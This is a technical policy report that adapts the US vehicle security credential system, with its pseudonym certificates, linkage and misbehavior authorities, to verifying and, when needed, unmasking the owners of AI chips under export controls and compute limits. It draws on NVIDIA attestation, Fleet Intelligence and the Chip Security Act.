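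A white paper from a Chinese industry alliance, which the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium also describes, sorts misbehavior reports by severity. Carmakers or local governments run local misbehavior authorities (MAs), which handle simple protocol errors such as expired certificates. Reports of implausible movement also go to a global MA. The MA can then work with the vehicle authority, the manufacturer or the police to remove the vehicle. This plan creates a direct link between the technical investigation and bodies that can identify an owner, a link the US design avoids.

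### Courts, police and unpaid bills

The US design has no procedure for police to ask who was driving, but it leaves them several ways to obtain information. Commercial operation has made some of these ways easier.

The most direct way to trace a certificate is to demand records. If different organizations hold them, investigators must serve an order on each, and any of them can object. If one company runs the RA and the PCA, a single order could produce everything needed to trace a certificate to its enrollment certificate, leaving only the search for the owner. Providers operate from several countries, so the law governing the demand may not be that of the place where the car drives. AUTOCRYPT's statement has a heading for disclosure in judicial or administrative procedures, but it applies to a root authority, which holds no records about individual cars. Drivers are affected by the practices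 of the RA, the PCA and the LAs.

5GAA's draft also lets a court order a revocation. Because published seeds make a revoked car recognizable, revoking a suspect's car would let the police and anyone else track it. The draft's list of grounds does not limit revocation to cars that send false messages.

The same list includes reasons unrelated to crime or safety: the authorities may revoke a device's certificates because the subscriber's agreement has ended or because the subscriber broke a license. In this policy the subscriber is the manufacturer or operator, so a driver could lose both the service and the protection against tracking because a carmaker changed suppliers. If the carmaker had 100,000 cars on the road, revoking them all would also exceed the revocation list's limit of 10,000 entries. In such a case the provider should stop issuing certificates and let the old ones expire. The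 policy would be safer if it allowed seeds to be published only for cars whose messages endanger others.

### How Europe manages without linkage authorities

The European system already works roughly that way. An Enrolment Authority knows each car's long-term identity, and an Authorization Authority, the counterpart of the PCA, issues the short-lived certificates. The car sends the Authorization Authority a request with a proof of enrollment that only the Enrolment Authority can read. The Enrolment Authority confirms that the car is entitled to certificates, and the Authorization Authority issues them without learning which car it is.

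In passive revocation, the Enrolment Authority removes a car by no longer confirming its requests for new certificates. A car with a three-month stock of certificates could then stay trusted for three months, compared with three years for a car with the stock used in the US design. Passive revocation is therefore practical only if cars connect often enough to manage with a small stock.

Governance is also simpler in Europe. The European Union publishes the certificate policy, the security policy and the rules for the central contact point. According to 5GAA, this spared Europe the uncertainty that American providers faced. Independent auditors can check an operator against one text. Europe also has radios in ordinary production cars, including the Volkswagens whose messages appear in the CAMASA dataset.

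Detection of misbehavior has lagged there as well. In December 2021 the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium noted that the certificate policy did not yet include a misbehavior authority. It recommended adding one in a later version so that detection would work the same way for cars enrolled under different root authorities. The root operators would take on the new tasks.

Without LAs, those tasks are harder to do privately. In the US design, an LA can confirm that two certificates belong to one car without knowing which car. In Europe, the Authorization Authority doesn't know the car's identity either, so an MA combining reports from different days would need help from the Enrolment Authority, which does. Linking two certificates and unmasking the car would then depend on the same authority. Researchers have proposed ways to limit what that authority reveals, such as the temporary codes in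 CoPRA, but it would still learn which car was under suspicion.

On the other hand, the European system has no linkage seeds that an insider could misuse or an MA could publish, and a car that loses its credentials by mistake does not become traceable. A European car that misbehaves may stay trusted for longer than an American one would if the MA, the LAs and the revocation list all worked promptly. There is less public evidence on whether they do than on any other part of the American system.

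## How AI chips identify themselves today and what has been proposed

Cars use changing certificates to conceal their identities because they broadcast to strangers. A current AI chip can also sign reports that trace back to a trusted root, but it signs them under a lasting identity. NVIDIA, the largest maker of these chips, issues its chips' certificates, runs a service that checks their reports, and offers software that can estimate their location. By early December 2026, Congress was close to requiring some location check on exported chips.

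### How a chip proves what it is

The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes open designs for data-center hardware, describes the general method. Security circuits in the device use a private identity key to attest to its current configuration. A verifier confirms that the device is authentic, then compares its claims with a policy. NVIDIA runs its own certificate system to authenticate its devices' keys.

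For NVIDIA's data-center graphics processing units (GPUs), NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what a verifier checks, and NVIDIA describes the exchange in its introduction to Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service. Together they give these steps:

1. The GPU receives a nonce, a number used only once, so that it cannot pass off an old report as new.
2. The GPU measures its firmware and settings, and signs the measurements with a key whose certificate leads to NVIDIA's root.
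3. The verifier checks the signature, the nonce and the chain of certificates, and asks an online service whether anyone has revoked them.
4. It compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA supplies for each version of the firmware and driver.
5. It returns a signed result that other software can read.

A passing result shows that a genuine GPU is running the expected firmware. The result also includes the hardware model and whether debugging is switched on. It has no field for the GPU's owner, location or workload. An optional field identifies the GPU's connections to the switches that join it to other GPUs, which might help show which chips are working together.

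Failing attestation is only limited evidence of misconduct. Some GPUs from NVIDIA's older Hopper generation permanently switch off a faulty memory channel during repair. NVIDIA warns that older drivers do not recognize the change, so a healthy chip can fail attestation. An overseer who unmasked every chip that failed would expose honest owners, just as a crude misbehavior detector would revoke the credentials of honest drivers' cars.

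### Who can link two reports

NVIDIA's verified results include a "universal entity ID", and an older version of the format also includes the GPU's UUID, a serial-style identifier. A universal entity ID is permanent under the internet standard for such tokens. NVIDIA does not state whether its ID can change, but if it stays the same, anyone who holds two results can link them by comparing the IDs.

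Certificates can also link reports to each other, because two reports signed under the same device certificate come from the same chip. Some devices derive their identity keys from inputs that can change, and the Open Compute Project notes that the key pair then changes too. The chip can still be recognized after such a change if its entity ID remains, so this isn't a privacy measure like the car's weekly supply of pseudonyms.

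The chip's one advantage over the car is that a stranger with a receiver learns nothing from its reports, because the chip sends them to particular parties and Fleet Intelligence uses a secure channel. The table shows what each party could learn, as inferred from NVIDIA's documents.

| Party | Can it link two reports from one chip? | What it knows about the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Data-center operator | Yes | It is the owner, or has a contract with the owner |
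| Customer renting the chip | Yes, if it obtains reports from the same chip twice | Which cloud company it pays |
| Verifier | Yes | Whatever the account or network address reveals |
| NVIDIA, when another company verifies | Probably, from requests about certificate status | Nothing from the request alone |
| Eavesdropper on an encrypted connection | No | At most, the network addresses |

Companies other than NVIDIA can verify its chips. Intel, for example, offers a service that checks attestation from H100 and B200 GPUs. But a verifier that follows NVIDIA's procedure asks whether the chip's certificates have been revoked every time it checks the chip, and it can't reuse a saved answer. If NVIDIA runs the service that answers, it can see when somebody checks a particular chip. Cars avoid this problem by downloading the whole revocation list, so nobody learns which certificate they are looking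 up.

NVIDIA's status codes also include a certificate "hold", which produces a warning. Ordinary certificate systems can lift a hold, whereas a car on the SCMS revocation list has to enroll again from scratch.

### Whether the maker can name the buyer

A device certificate identifies a chip but doesn't name its owner. To find the owner, NVIDIA needs sales records, and many chips pass through server makers or resellers before they reach the company that runs them. The first buyer in NVIDIA's records may therefore not be the current owner, and a chip sold secondhand is even harder to trace.

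Fleet Intelligence largely closes this gap for enrolled machines. According to NVIDIA's *Inventory*, a guide to the service, the customer registers each machine with an enrollment token it creates. NVIDIA can then connect the machine's GPUs to a customer account. For these chips, one company holds the kinds of record that the vehicle design divides between the RA and the PCA.

A chip's maker need not be the only issuer of its identities. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a network adapter, the ConnectX-9, that leaves the factory with NVIDIA's certificate but has spare slots for customers' certificate chains. A GPU with similar slots could carry an overseer's certificates alongside the maker's. The overseer's certificates would protect the owner only if the chip could report under them without also revealing its factory identity.

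### Estimating where a chip is

Fleet Intelligence uses an open-source program on each server to collect data on temperature, power use, errors and configuration, and send it to NVIDIA's cloud service. The tool was not designed mainly for regulators. The operator sees the results on a dashboard, where it can group machines by site. The operator's own software supplies the group labels, so on their own they don't prove where a machine is.

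NVIDIA's software gets independent evidence of a chip's location by timing messages between the chip and NVIDIA's servers, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, which relays a Reuters report. The resulting estimate is about as accurate as looking up a location from an internet address.

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond. If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 2,000 kilometers, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the server, which would rule out China. A slow response proves much less, because a congested network or an indirect route also causes delay, and a smuggler can make a chip look farther away but not closer.

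Checking a chip's location by timing its reply works only if that chip produces the reply. If the server's ordinary software replies, a dishonest operator could leave a server in Singapore to answer for GPUs that have been moved elsewhere. Having the GPU sign a fresh nonce would prevent this, but the measured delay would then include the signing time. An unexplained delay of 50 milliseconds would add 5,000 kilometers to the possible distance, so the check is useful only if signing is fast or takes a predictable time.

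NVIDIA has not explained precisely how it will verify location during audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, but it does not support attestation on Hopper, the oldest of the three. Hopper GPUs can produce signed evidence for other verifiers, but Fleet Intelligence does not check it.

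### From optional monitoring to a condition of sale

The software was optional when NVIDIA introduced it in 2025. NVIDIA described it as read-only, unable to change how a GPU operates, and stated that its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors." Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that optional software might do little against smugglers, who have good reason not to install it.

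The industry opposed compulsory tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking mandates in a pending bill "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, later recalled NVIDIA's representatives telling him privately that of course the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which cites an interview in MIT Technology Review. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when asked to confirm his account.

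On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool would let them verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. NVIDIA also promised to keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

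The service covered just over 100,000 GPUs at that point, fewer than the hundreds of thousands that NVIDIA runs in its own cloud. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that NVIDIA has disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties. A customer that wants more chips still has a strong reason to comply. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that an executive at a server company with a hub in Malaysia promised to adopt the tool if it helps his customers get approval.

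NVIDIA's denial of hardware tracking is compatible with this monitoring because the customer installs the monitoring software, which runs on the server. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* quotes the company as rejecting "secret tracking devices", which is narrower than rejecting all tracking. The new requirement adds no means of switching a chip off remotely.

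### The Chip Security Act and related rules

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, prompted the dispute. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. That version did not require chipmakers to build in location tracking or remote disabling. It recognized some existing business practices as security mechanisms and let the Commerce Department waive parts of the rules that would harm US competitiveness.

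*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which would require exported chips, within a year of enactment, to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably verify whether someone has diverted them, "to the maximum extent practicable". Software, firmware, hardware or physical measures would all qualify, as would periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that owners could move smuggled chips out before a scheduled audit. Unannounced visits would help, since inspectors could compare the serial numbers in the racks with the inventory.

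The bill would also create records about owners. According to ZDNet Korea, the Commerce Department would have to write rules on reporting unapproved chip movements and changes of end user. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that makers would also have to pass on credible information about possible diversion. A government could therefore learn who has a chip even if the chip's reports named no one.

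By early December the bill had not become law, but its chances had improved greatly. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The act was set to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

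Commerce Department rules that took effect in November 2026 are meant to stop companies from getting around export limits by renting chips in third countries. Martin says they require licenses to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. A location check doesn't show who is renting a chip, so enforcing limits on remote access also requires the cloud company's customer records.

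The Senate has also passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, but the House has not voted on it yet. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, informants could receive 10 to 30 percent of the fines their information leads to, and credible reports would trigger an investigation within 60 days.

### Reports that confirm compliance without naming the owner

None of these measures is meant to hide an owner from the overseer. Researchers have paid more attention to hiding the workload. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposed that firmware on AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model being trained that an inspector could later retrieve. The developer would keep enough information about the training run to show how it produced those snapshots. The aim was to verify limits on large training runs while keeping models and data confidential. But the framework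 also monitors the supply chain so that nobody can secretly amass chips, which requires someone to know where the chips went.

To hide which chip is reporting, designers could borrow an older method, direct anonymous attestation, which some security chips in personal computers support. A device proves that it holds a secret certified by the issuer without showing which certified device it is. In the elliptic-curve version, the device has a secret number f. For a label such as "March 2027", a hash function gives a point Q on the curve, and the device reports under the pseudonym

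P = fQ

The same label always gives the same pseudonym, so a verifier can link a chip's reports within March. A new label in April gives a new pseudonym that nobody can feasibly match to the old one without knowing f. The device also supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the issuer certified f, which convinces the verifier without revealing f. If a thief publishes a stolen f, verifiers can calculate its pseudonym for any label and reject reports that use it.

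This gives strong privacy, but if a chip breaks a rule and its secret has not leaked, even the issuer cannot tell which chip it was. Group signatures allow conditional identification. Each signature hides which group member made it, but a designated "opener" can identify the signer. Several bodies can share the opener's key so that none can use it alone, much as the police, a judge and a data protection agency would share the key to a car's V-token.

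Both methods hide a chip only within its group, and neither hides the network address it reports from. They are general cryptographic tools, and NVIDIA's documents on GPU attestation describe neither of them. Fleet Intelligence, the Chip Security Act as reported, and Shavit's framework do not split the power to link a chip's reports between authorities the way the SCMS does for vehicles. Applying split linkage to AI chips would therefore require a new design.

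### What an overseer would want to unmask

The reason for unmasking a chip determines what the overseer needs to learn, and some violations leave no pseudonymous report to start from.

An overseer might try to identify a smuggled chip after a signed reply places it outside its approved area, an inspection finds it missing, or a whistleblower reports it. A late reply alone would justify a closer look but not an accusation. The overseer would want the chip's serial number and last lawful owner, to find out where the chip left the approved supply chain.

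Unexplained electricity use, purchase records or a tip could reveal a large cluster of undeclared chips. If the chips have never sent a report, there is no report to unmask. The overseer would have to compare chip makers' sales with owners' declarations, then inspect the suspected site.

To reveal a training run above a compute limit, signed records of computation would have to show that chips working together had exceeded it. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A cluster of 100,000 chips would reach the limit in about 29 days, although no single chip's activity would look unusual. Current GPU attestation doesn't include a count of operations, and high power use doesn't show whether a cluster is training one model or serving thousands of customers. The overseer would want to identify the developer, who may be renting the chips from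 their owner.

Two fresh replies signed with the same chip's key would be strong evidence that someone had copied the key if they came from places too far apart for one device to have sent both. If a server in Singapore receives a reply within 10 milliseconds and a server in Frankfurt receives one just as fast in the same second, two devices must be using the key. The overseer would need to find both, because the owner of the genuine chip may be a victim. A careful thief could avoid this test by using the copy only while the original is switched off.

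## Applying the vehicle design to AI chips

The SCMS for AI chips described here is hypothetical, based on the vehicle design and existing proposals for chips. It assumes 10 million chips, each sending one signed report an hour under a new certificate.

The overseer would still know who owns which chips, because it would need those records to detect chips that never reported. The pseudonyms would hide whose chips sent a particular report, so nobody could use the reports to track how busy a company's data centers were or when it started a large training run. The overseer would trace a report to its source only after the report showed a violation.

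### Who would do what

| Vehicle role | Counterpart for chips | What it would know |
|---|---|---|
| Enrollment Certificate Authority | The chip maker, or a body that can check the maker's certificates | Each chip's serial number, registered owner and enrollment certificate |
| RA | A company or agency that serves many owners and belongs to none of them | Which chip is asking for certificates |
| PCA | A separate issuer of reporting certificates | The contents of each certificate |
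| Two LAs | Two bodies in different countries | Each its own half of the linkage values |
| Location obscurer proxy | A relay run by another organization | The network address a report comes from |
| Other cars | One verifier that receives all the reports | What each report contains |
| MA | The regulator or treaty body that judges violations | Suspicious reports, and the answers to its questions about them |
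| None | A panel that approves each unmasking | The evidence in that case |

The maker is a natural choice to enroll chips because it already certifies their factory keys. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), anyone who checks an NVIDIA GPU's report first verifies a chain of five certificates, one of which identifies the individual device. In the new system, only the enrollment authority and inspectors should see that certificate. The maker should not also run the RA or the PCA, because it has sales records and, for some machines, customer accounts.

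A carmaker can run its own RA, but a chip owner should not. During an investigation, the PCA tells the MA which RA requested a certificate. If a cloud company ran its own RA, the MA would learn which company owned the chip.

### One chip from enrollment to unmasking

Suppose someone alters a chip's firmware to disable its operation counter, and three of the chip's reports in one week show the change.

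1. Before the chip enters service, it signs a fresh random number with its factory key. The enrollment authority checks the signature, records the serial number and owner, and issues an enrollment certificate.
2. The chip sends its butterfly key seeds to the RA through the proxy. The RA turns them into 168 requests for each week, attaches an encrypted half from each LA, and mixes them with requests from other chips. The PCA issues the certificates.
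3. Every hour, the chip signs a report under its next certificate and sends it through the proxy. The verifier checks the signature and the firmware measurements.
4. The verifier passes the three suspicious reports to the MA. The PCA supplies the encrypted halves, and an LA confirms that all three reports came from one chip.
5. The MA takes the evidence to the panel. If the panel agrees, the PCA provides the hash of the request behind one of the certificates, and the RA finds the matching enrollment certificate and blocks it.
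6. The RA gives the enrollment certificate to the MA, and the enrollment authority looks up the serial number and registered owner.
7. Inspectors visit the site and have the chip sign another random number with its factory key, to confirm that they have found the right one.

The SCMS procedure ends when the RA blocks the vehicle's enrollment certificate, which the RA never shows to the MA. The version for AI chips adds the panel, the disclosure and the inspection.

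### Why scale is not the obstacle

Each chip needs far more certificates than a car, but there are far fewer chips.

| | Cars, as planned | Chips, as assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 300 million | 10 million |
| Certificates per device per week | 20 | 168 |
| Certificates per year | About 300 billion | About 87 billion |
| Certificates per second | About 9,500 | About 2,800 |

Nine-byte linkage values would also be long enough. With 1.68 billion in use each week, two would collide by chance about once every 64 years.

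Revoking a cluster of 100,000 chips through linkage seeds would require a list of about 4 megabytes, at 40 bytes per chip. That is ten times the size of the list that every car must have room for, but only the verifier would need the chip list, and the verifier could be an ordinary server. Each week it would calculate 16.8 million linkage values for the revoked cluster, which would take up about 150 megabytes.

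The closest existing parallel is in a paper by researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and NVIDIA. *Penrose* (McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for a chip designer to collect performance data from customers' GPUs without learning who sent it. An aggregation server adds up encrypted data from many GPUs, and a second server, run by the chip designer, can decrypt only the totals. As in the SCMS, privacy depends on the two operators not colluding.

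Penrose ran its software on 32 GPUs and simulated a fleet of 100,000. One small rented server could handle that fleet for about $6,000 a year, and the average slowdown was 0.045 percent. At the same rate, 10 million chips would need 100 such servers, which would cost about $600,000 a year. This is only a rough guide, because signed compliance reports would need different processing. The design also has no way to trace data back to a chip that breaks a rule, which is the harder part of the problem.

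### Large owners in the shuffle

A pile of 10,000 requests, the size used in the vehicle proof of concept, holds a week's requests for 500 cars but for only about 60 chips. The RA could easily fix this by putting each of a chip's 168 weekly requests in a different pile, since the chip fleet would fill 168,000 piles a week.

Large owners are a harder problem. An operator with 100,000 chips needs 16.8 million certificates a week. If it enrolls all its chips at once and the RA handles requests in order of arrival, 1,680 consecutive piles will contain only that operator's requests. The PCA could infer that one owner holds all those certificates, and might identify the owner from news of a large data center opening that week. Unmasking a single certificate would then confirm the source of millions of reports.

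The RA should therefore draw every pile from the whole fleet. An operator with 1 percent of the chips would then supply about 100 of the 10,000 requests in each pile. But mixing cannot reduce an owner's share of the certificates below its share of the chips. If five companies each owned 15 percent of the chips and many small owners held the rest, two certificates picked at random would have the same owner about one time in nine. The designers of the vehicle system did not have to deal with this because car ownership is so widely spread.

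The RA could hide a large owner better by adding requests for chips that don't exist. But for a company with 10 percent of the chips to receive only 1 percent of the certificates, the PCA would have to issue ten times as many certificates, or about 870 billion a year. That is nearly three times the number planned for cars. The extra certificates would also mislead only the PCA, because the verifier would receive no reports that use them.

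Pooling works only if owners use the same authorities. Brecht and colleagues allow a PCA to serve a single region, manufacturer or type of device. For chips, each such division would shrink the pool, and the issuer's name on a certificate would reveal which pool a chip belonged to. A country that insisted on its own PCA would give up much of the protection, especially if it had only two or three large operators.

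### One listener and chips that stay put

The SCMS was not designed to stop an eavesdropper who hears every message a car sends. The chip verifier is in that position because it receives all 10 million reports every hour, so it can look for patterns that link them without asking an LA.

Timing is one such pattern. A chip that always reports at 17 minutes past the hour would be easy to follow from one certificate to the next, so each chip should choose a new random minute every hour. The contents of the reports could also link different chips. If 100,000 chips switch from reporting "busy" to reporting "idle" in the same hour, they probably belong to one cluster whose training run has paused. A rare chip model would stand out like a car of unusual size.

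The remedy is to put less in each report. A report could contain only a statement of whether the chip had stayed within the rules and a hash of a detailed log kept on site. The hash would be computed from the log and a secret random number, so it would reveal nothing by itself. After an unmasking, inspectors could recompute the hash to confirm that nobody had changed the log. But the MA would have less evidence for deciding whether to unmask the chip.

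Chips also stay on known networks. The proxy hides their addresses from the verifier, but a proxy that handled all of an owner's traffic could record when each data center reported. The Penrose design avoids a single proxy by using Tor, a public network that passes traffic through several computers. Each GPU opens a new path for every transmission, so the aggregation server cannot link transmissions by their source. According to McDougall and colleagues, 100,000 GPUs would add only 2 megabytes a second to Tor's traffic. A government that controls a data center's connection could still see encrypted reports leave the data center.

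Any such relay conflicts with checking location by timing replies. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how several "landmark" servers in known places could measure how long a chip takes to answer a challenge and combine their estimates. A relay that added 20 milliseconds could make a distance estimate wrong by 2,000 kilometers. Without the relay, the landmarks would receive the chip's network address. And since a chip in a data center doesn't move, its location would be the same every hour, which would help link all its reports.

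Keeping the two tasks separate would be better. Landmark servers could check each chip's location openly, under its serial number, since the overseer already knows where the chip is supposed to be. The RA could then refuse certificates to any chip that had not recently passed that check. The verifier would know that every report came from a chip in an approved place without learning which place.

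This fits existing ideas for export enforcement. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests running timing checks continuously and following up with video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. It notes that timing checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. A chip in storage would also need no reporting certificates, so the RA would not notice if it went missing.

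### Linking many chips in one run

Linkage values connect one device's messages over time, but to enforce a limit on training, the overseer needs to connect many devices that are working together. A cluster of 100,000 chips that passed 10²⁶ operations in 29 days would send about 69 million reports, under certificates from 100,000 unrelated seed chains. If the MA asked an LA whether reports from two of these chips came from the same device, the LA would correctly answer no, so the MA could ask about every pair without discovering the training run.

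The vehicle standard contains part of a solution. IEEE's data types for revocation lists include group entries, each with one seed from each of two LAs. For chips, each certificate could carry a second linkage value derived from seeds assigned to a whole cluster. An LA could then confirm that two reports came from the same cluster, and one entry of about 40 bytes could cover all 100,000 chips, which would otherwise need 4 megabytes of individual entries. The standard also permits group entries with a single seed. A chip system should not use these, because the LA that supplied the seed could link an entire cluster's reports by itself.

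Cluster seeds work best when an owner uses its own machines for one job. But a cloud company may divide a cluster among 50 customers, and one customer may rent chips in several clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) warns that a customer turned away by one provider can split the work among several others. Grouping chips by owner or site would miss work split this way, and would wrongly link customers who share a building.

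The alternative is to group reports by training run. Chips that work together could agree on a random label when the job starts and attach it to their reports. They could also encrypt their operation counts homomorphically, as Penrose does. An aggregator would add up the encrypted counts for each label, and the MA would decrypt only the total. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, each chip's hourly count is about 1.4 × 10¹⁸, which fits in the 64-bit numbers that McDougall and colleagues planned for. If the total stayed below the limit, nobody would need to link or unmask anything.

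The aggregator could not read the counts, but it would still see how many reports carried each label, and 69 million reports from chips of known speed would suggest a very large run. It should therefore be independent of both the verifier and the MA.

A developer could also cheat by dividing the run among four labels, each with a total of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. To stop this, the hardware would have to detect when chips with different labels exchange training data. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that might do this. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that monitors all the data going in and out. These processors could combine their records into one claim, for example that a model took less than a stated amount of computing to train, without revealing the exact figure.

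No such chip is available. Ansari reviews 20 ways to govern AI hardware and lists on-chip counting of operations among those that still need research and development. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that deploying them widely enough would take another four years. NVIDIA's H100 already has counters that track operations, but its designers intended them for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat.

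Overseers could instead measure activity from outside the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses taps on the network links between chips, and sensors that measure properties such as power draw. These could expose a divided run even if the chips' reports concealed it. But the people who install a network tap know whose building they are in, so pseudonyms would not hide the owner's identity from them. An overseer that relied mainly on taps would have to protect owners by limiting what the taps record and who can read it.

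### Revocation for chips that are online

Cars need a public revocation list because they must judge one another's messages while offline. Chips in data centers are usually online and report to one verifier. The overseer could therefore use passive revocation, as Europe does for cars, but with a much smaller stock of certificates. If each chip received only a day's supply of 24 certificates, a bad chip would lose its credentials within a day. The RA would handle about 116 downloads a second, and the PCA would issue no more certificates than before.

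This would remove one of the worst side effects of the vehicle design. The LAs would never publish seeds, so revoking a chip would not make it traceable to everyone. The RA could also easily correct a mistaken revocation by issuing certificates again. The temporary revocation that Simplicio and colleagues designed for cars would need no special cryptography here.

The LAs would then have only an investigative role, but they would still be worth keeping. Without them, the RA would help link certificates and could warn an owner under suspicion, as in the vehicle design without LAs. Chip owners are often powerful companies that could pressure the RA to warn them.

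A chip can keep computing after it loses its certificates. Petrie and colleagues suggest that guarantee processors might block the chip unless they install a firmware update about every three months. They also mention expiring licenses, as does *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which discusses an offline version. With either method, withdrawing approval would eventually stop the chip. But whoever controlled the renewals could shut down another country's data centers, so few governments would leave that decision to a single authority.

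The vehicle system never had to detect silence, because a car that stops broadcasting does not mislead anyone. A chip that stops reporting, however, may be on its way to a smuggler. If 1,000 chips went silent, the verifier would receive 9,999,000 reports an hour instead of 10 million, but could not tell which chips had stopped reporting. The RA could not identify them either, because it knows which chips collected certificates but not which ones used them.

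Receipts could close this gap. The verifier would answer each valid report with a blind signature, signing a number it can't see and would not recognize later. The chip would give the RA its 24 receipts to get the next day's certificates. The RA could count them and notice if a chip had stopped reporting, but neither it nor the verifier could match a receipt to a report. Since each certificate could be used to get only one receipt, a working chip would have no extra receipts to cover for a missing chip. Owners would need a way to declare repairs and power cuts, and inspectors could check some of those declarations.

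### The step that names an owner

Once the RA discloses an enrollment certificate, the enrollment authority can give the MA a serial number and a registered owner. The ownership record may be out of date, since many chips pass through resellers. According to Avellar and Grunewald, export filings record what a company has received over time but not what it has now. One class of approved foreign data centers must already keep inventory logs and report to the US government twice a year, but others don't have to.

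The certificates could help keep the register current. If a sale ended a chip's enrollment, the buyer would have to register before the RA issued any more certificates. This would give honest buyers a reason to insist on proper paperwork. It would not stop a front company from registering correctly on behalf of someone else, so the overseer would still need to check corporate records for hidden owners.

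Even a correct address does not guarantee that the chip is there. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men smuggled servers to China and set out non-working replicas, with copied labels and serial-number stickers, for inspectors to find. Because stickers are easy to copy, inspectors need a signature from the chip's factory key.

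If the violation is an oversized training run, the MA also needs to know who was renting the chips. The cloud provider's billing records should show this, and Ansari rates using such records as feasible today. But each provider has records only for its own customers. If a run were split among three providers, the MA would have to unmask chips at all three and compare their records.

Some accusations will be wrong. Violations should be rare, so even a good test could produce more false alarms than real cases. Ansari cites software that recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative data centers. At that rate it would misjudge about 500 of every 10,000 jobs, and nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

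Owners should therefore have a chance to respond before the RA names them. The MA could publish the suspicious certificate, and the owner, who would recognize it, could reply through the proxy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one way to provide evidence, in which a data center that both sides trust repeats part of the computation and reveals only whether it matches what the owner declared. But the data center would see the developer's code and might recognize whose it was. An owner might also use the delay to move the chips, so the MA would need a faster procedure for suspected smuggling.

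### Who decides to unmask

The SCMS splits the records needed to revoke a car's credentials among separate authorities, but it leaves the decision to revoke them to the misbehavior authority. In the design that Chen and colleagues examined, nobody supervised that authority's requests. A wrongful unmasking of an AI chip could reveal to a government what a rival's data center was doing, so the decision to unmask a chip should be split too.

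Two models from the vehicle literature are approval by a data protection agency, as in the scheme by Bißmeyer and colleagues, and a vote by electors, as in the SCMS. Brecht and colleagues recommend 2n + 1 electors so that the system can survive the loss or corruption of n. An unmasking panel could likewise have five members from different organizations and require three of them to sign.

The panel's signatures would bind only an RA that chose to respect them. A stronger version would have the RA encrypt its record of which request belongs to which chip, using a key split among the panel members. Three members would have to contribute their pieces before anyone could read an entry. An honest RA would then have no readable records to hand over if a court or an intruder demanded them. Auditors would still have to check for a readable copy, since a dishonest RA could keep one.

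### When an owner is a state

Dividing authority among separate organizations may not be enough to protect the records of AI chips, because some chip owners are governments and others are companies that governments depend on. A state can order every authority on its territory to hand over records or obstruct an investigation, even if each is run by a different company.

Placing the LAs in different countries prevents any one government from using its laws to obtain both sets of seeds, but it also creates a risk of deadlock. The MA needs seeds from both LAs to find all the reports that a chip or cluster has sent, so a government could protect its own chips by forbidding the LA on its territory to cooperate. A single refusal would not stop the MA from checking whether two reports came from the same chip, because it can ask either LA.

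Three LAs could avoid this. Each linkage value would combine three parts by exclusive-or instead of two, and each LA would hold the seeds for two of the parts:

| | Seeds for part A | Seeds for part B | Seeds for part C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First LA | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second LA | No | Yes | Yes |
| Third LA | Yes | No | Yes |

Any two LAs together have all the seeds, but no LA has them all alone. One government therefore could not link a chip's reports by itself, or stop the other two LAs from linking them. The third LA would also help expose a lie. If two LAs disagree about whether two reports came from the same chip, the MA knows only that one of them is wrong, but a third answer would usually show which. Adding the third LA would add little data, since a revocation entry would grow from about 40 bytes to 60.

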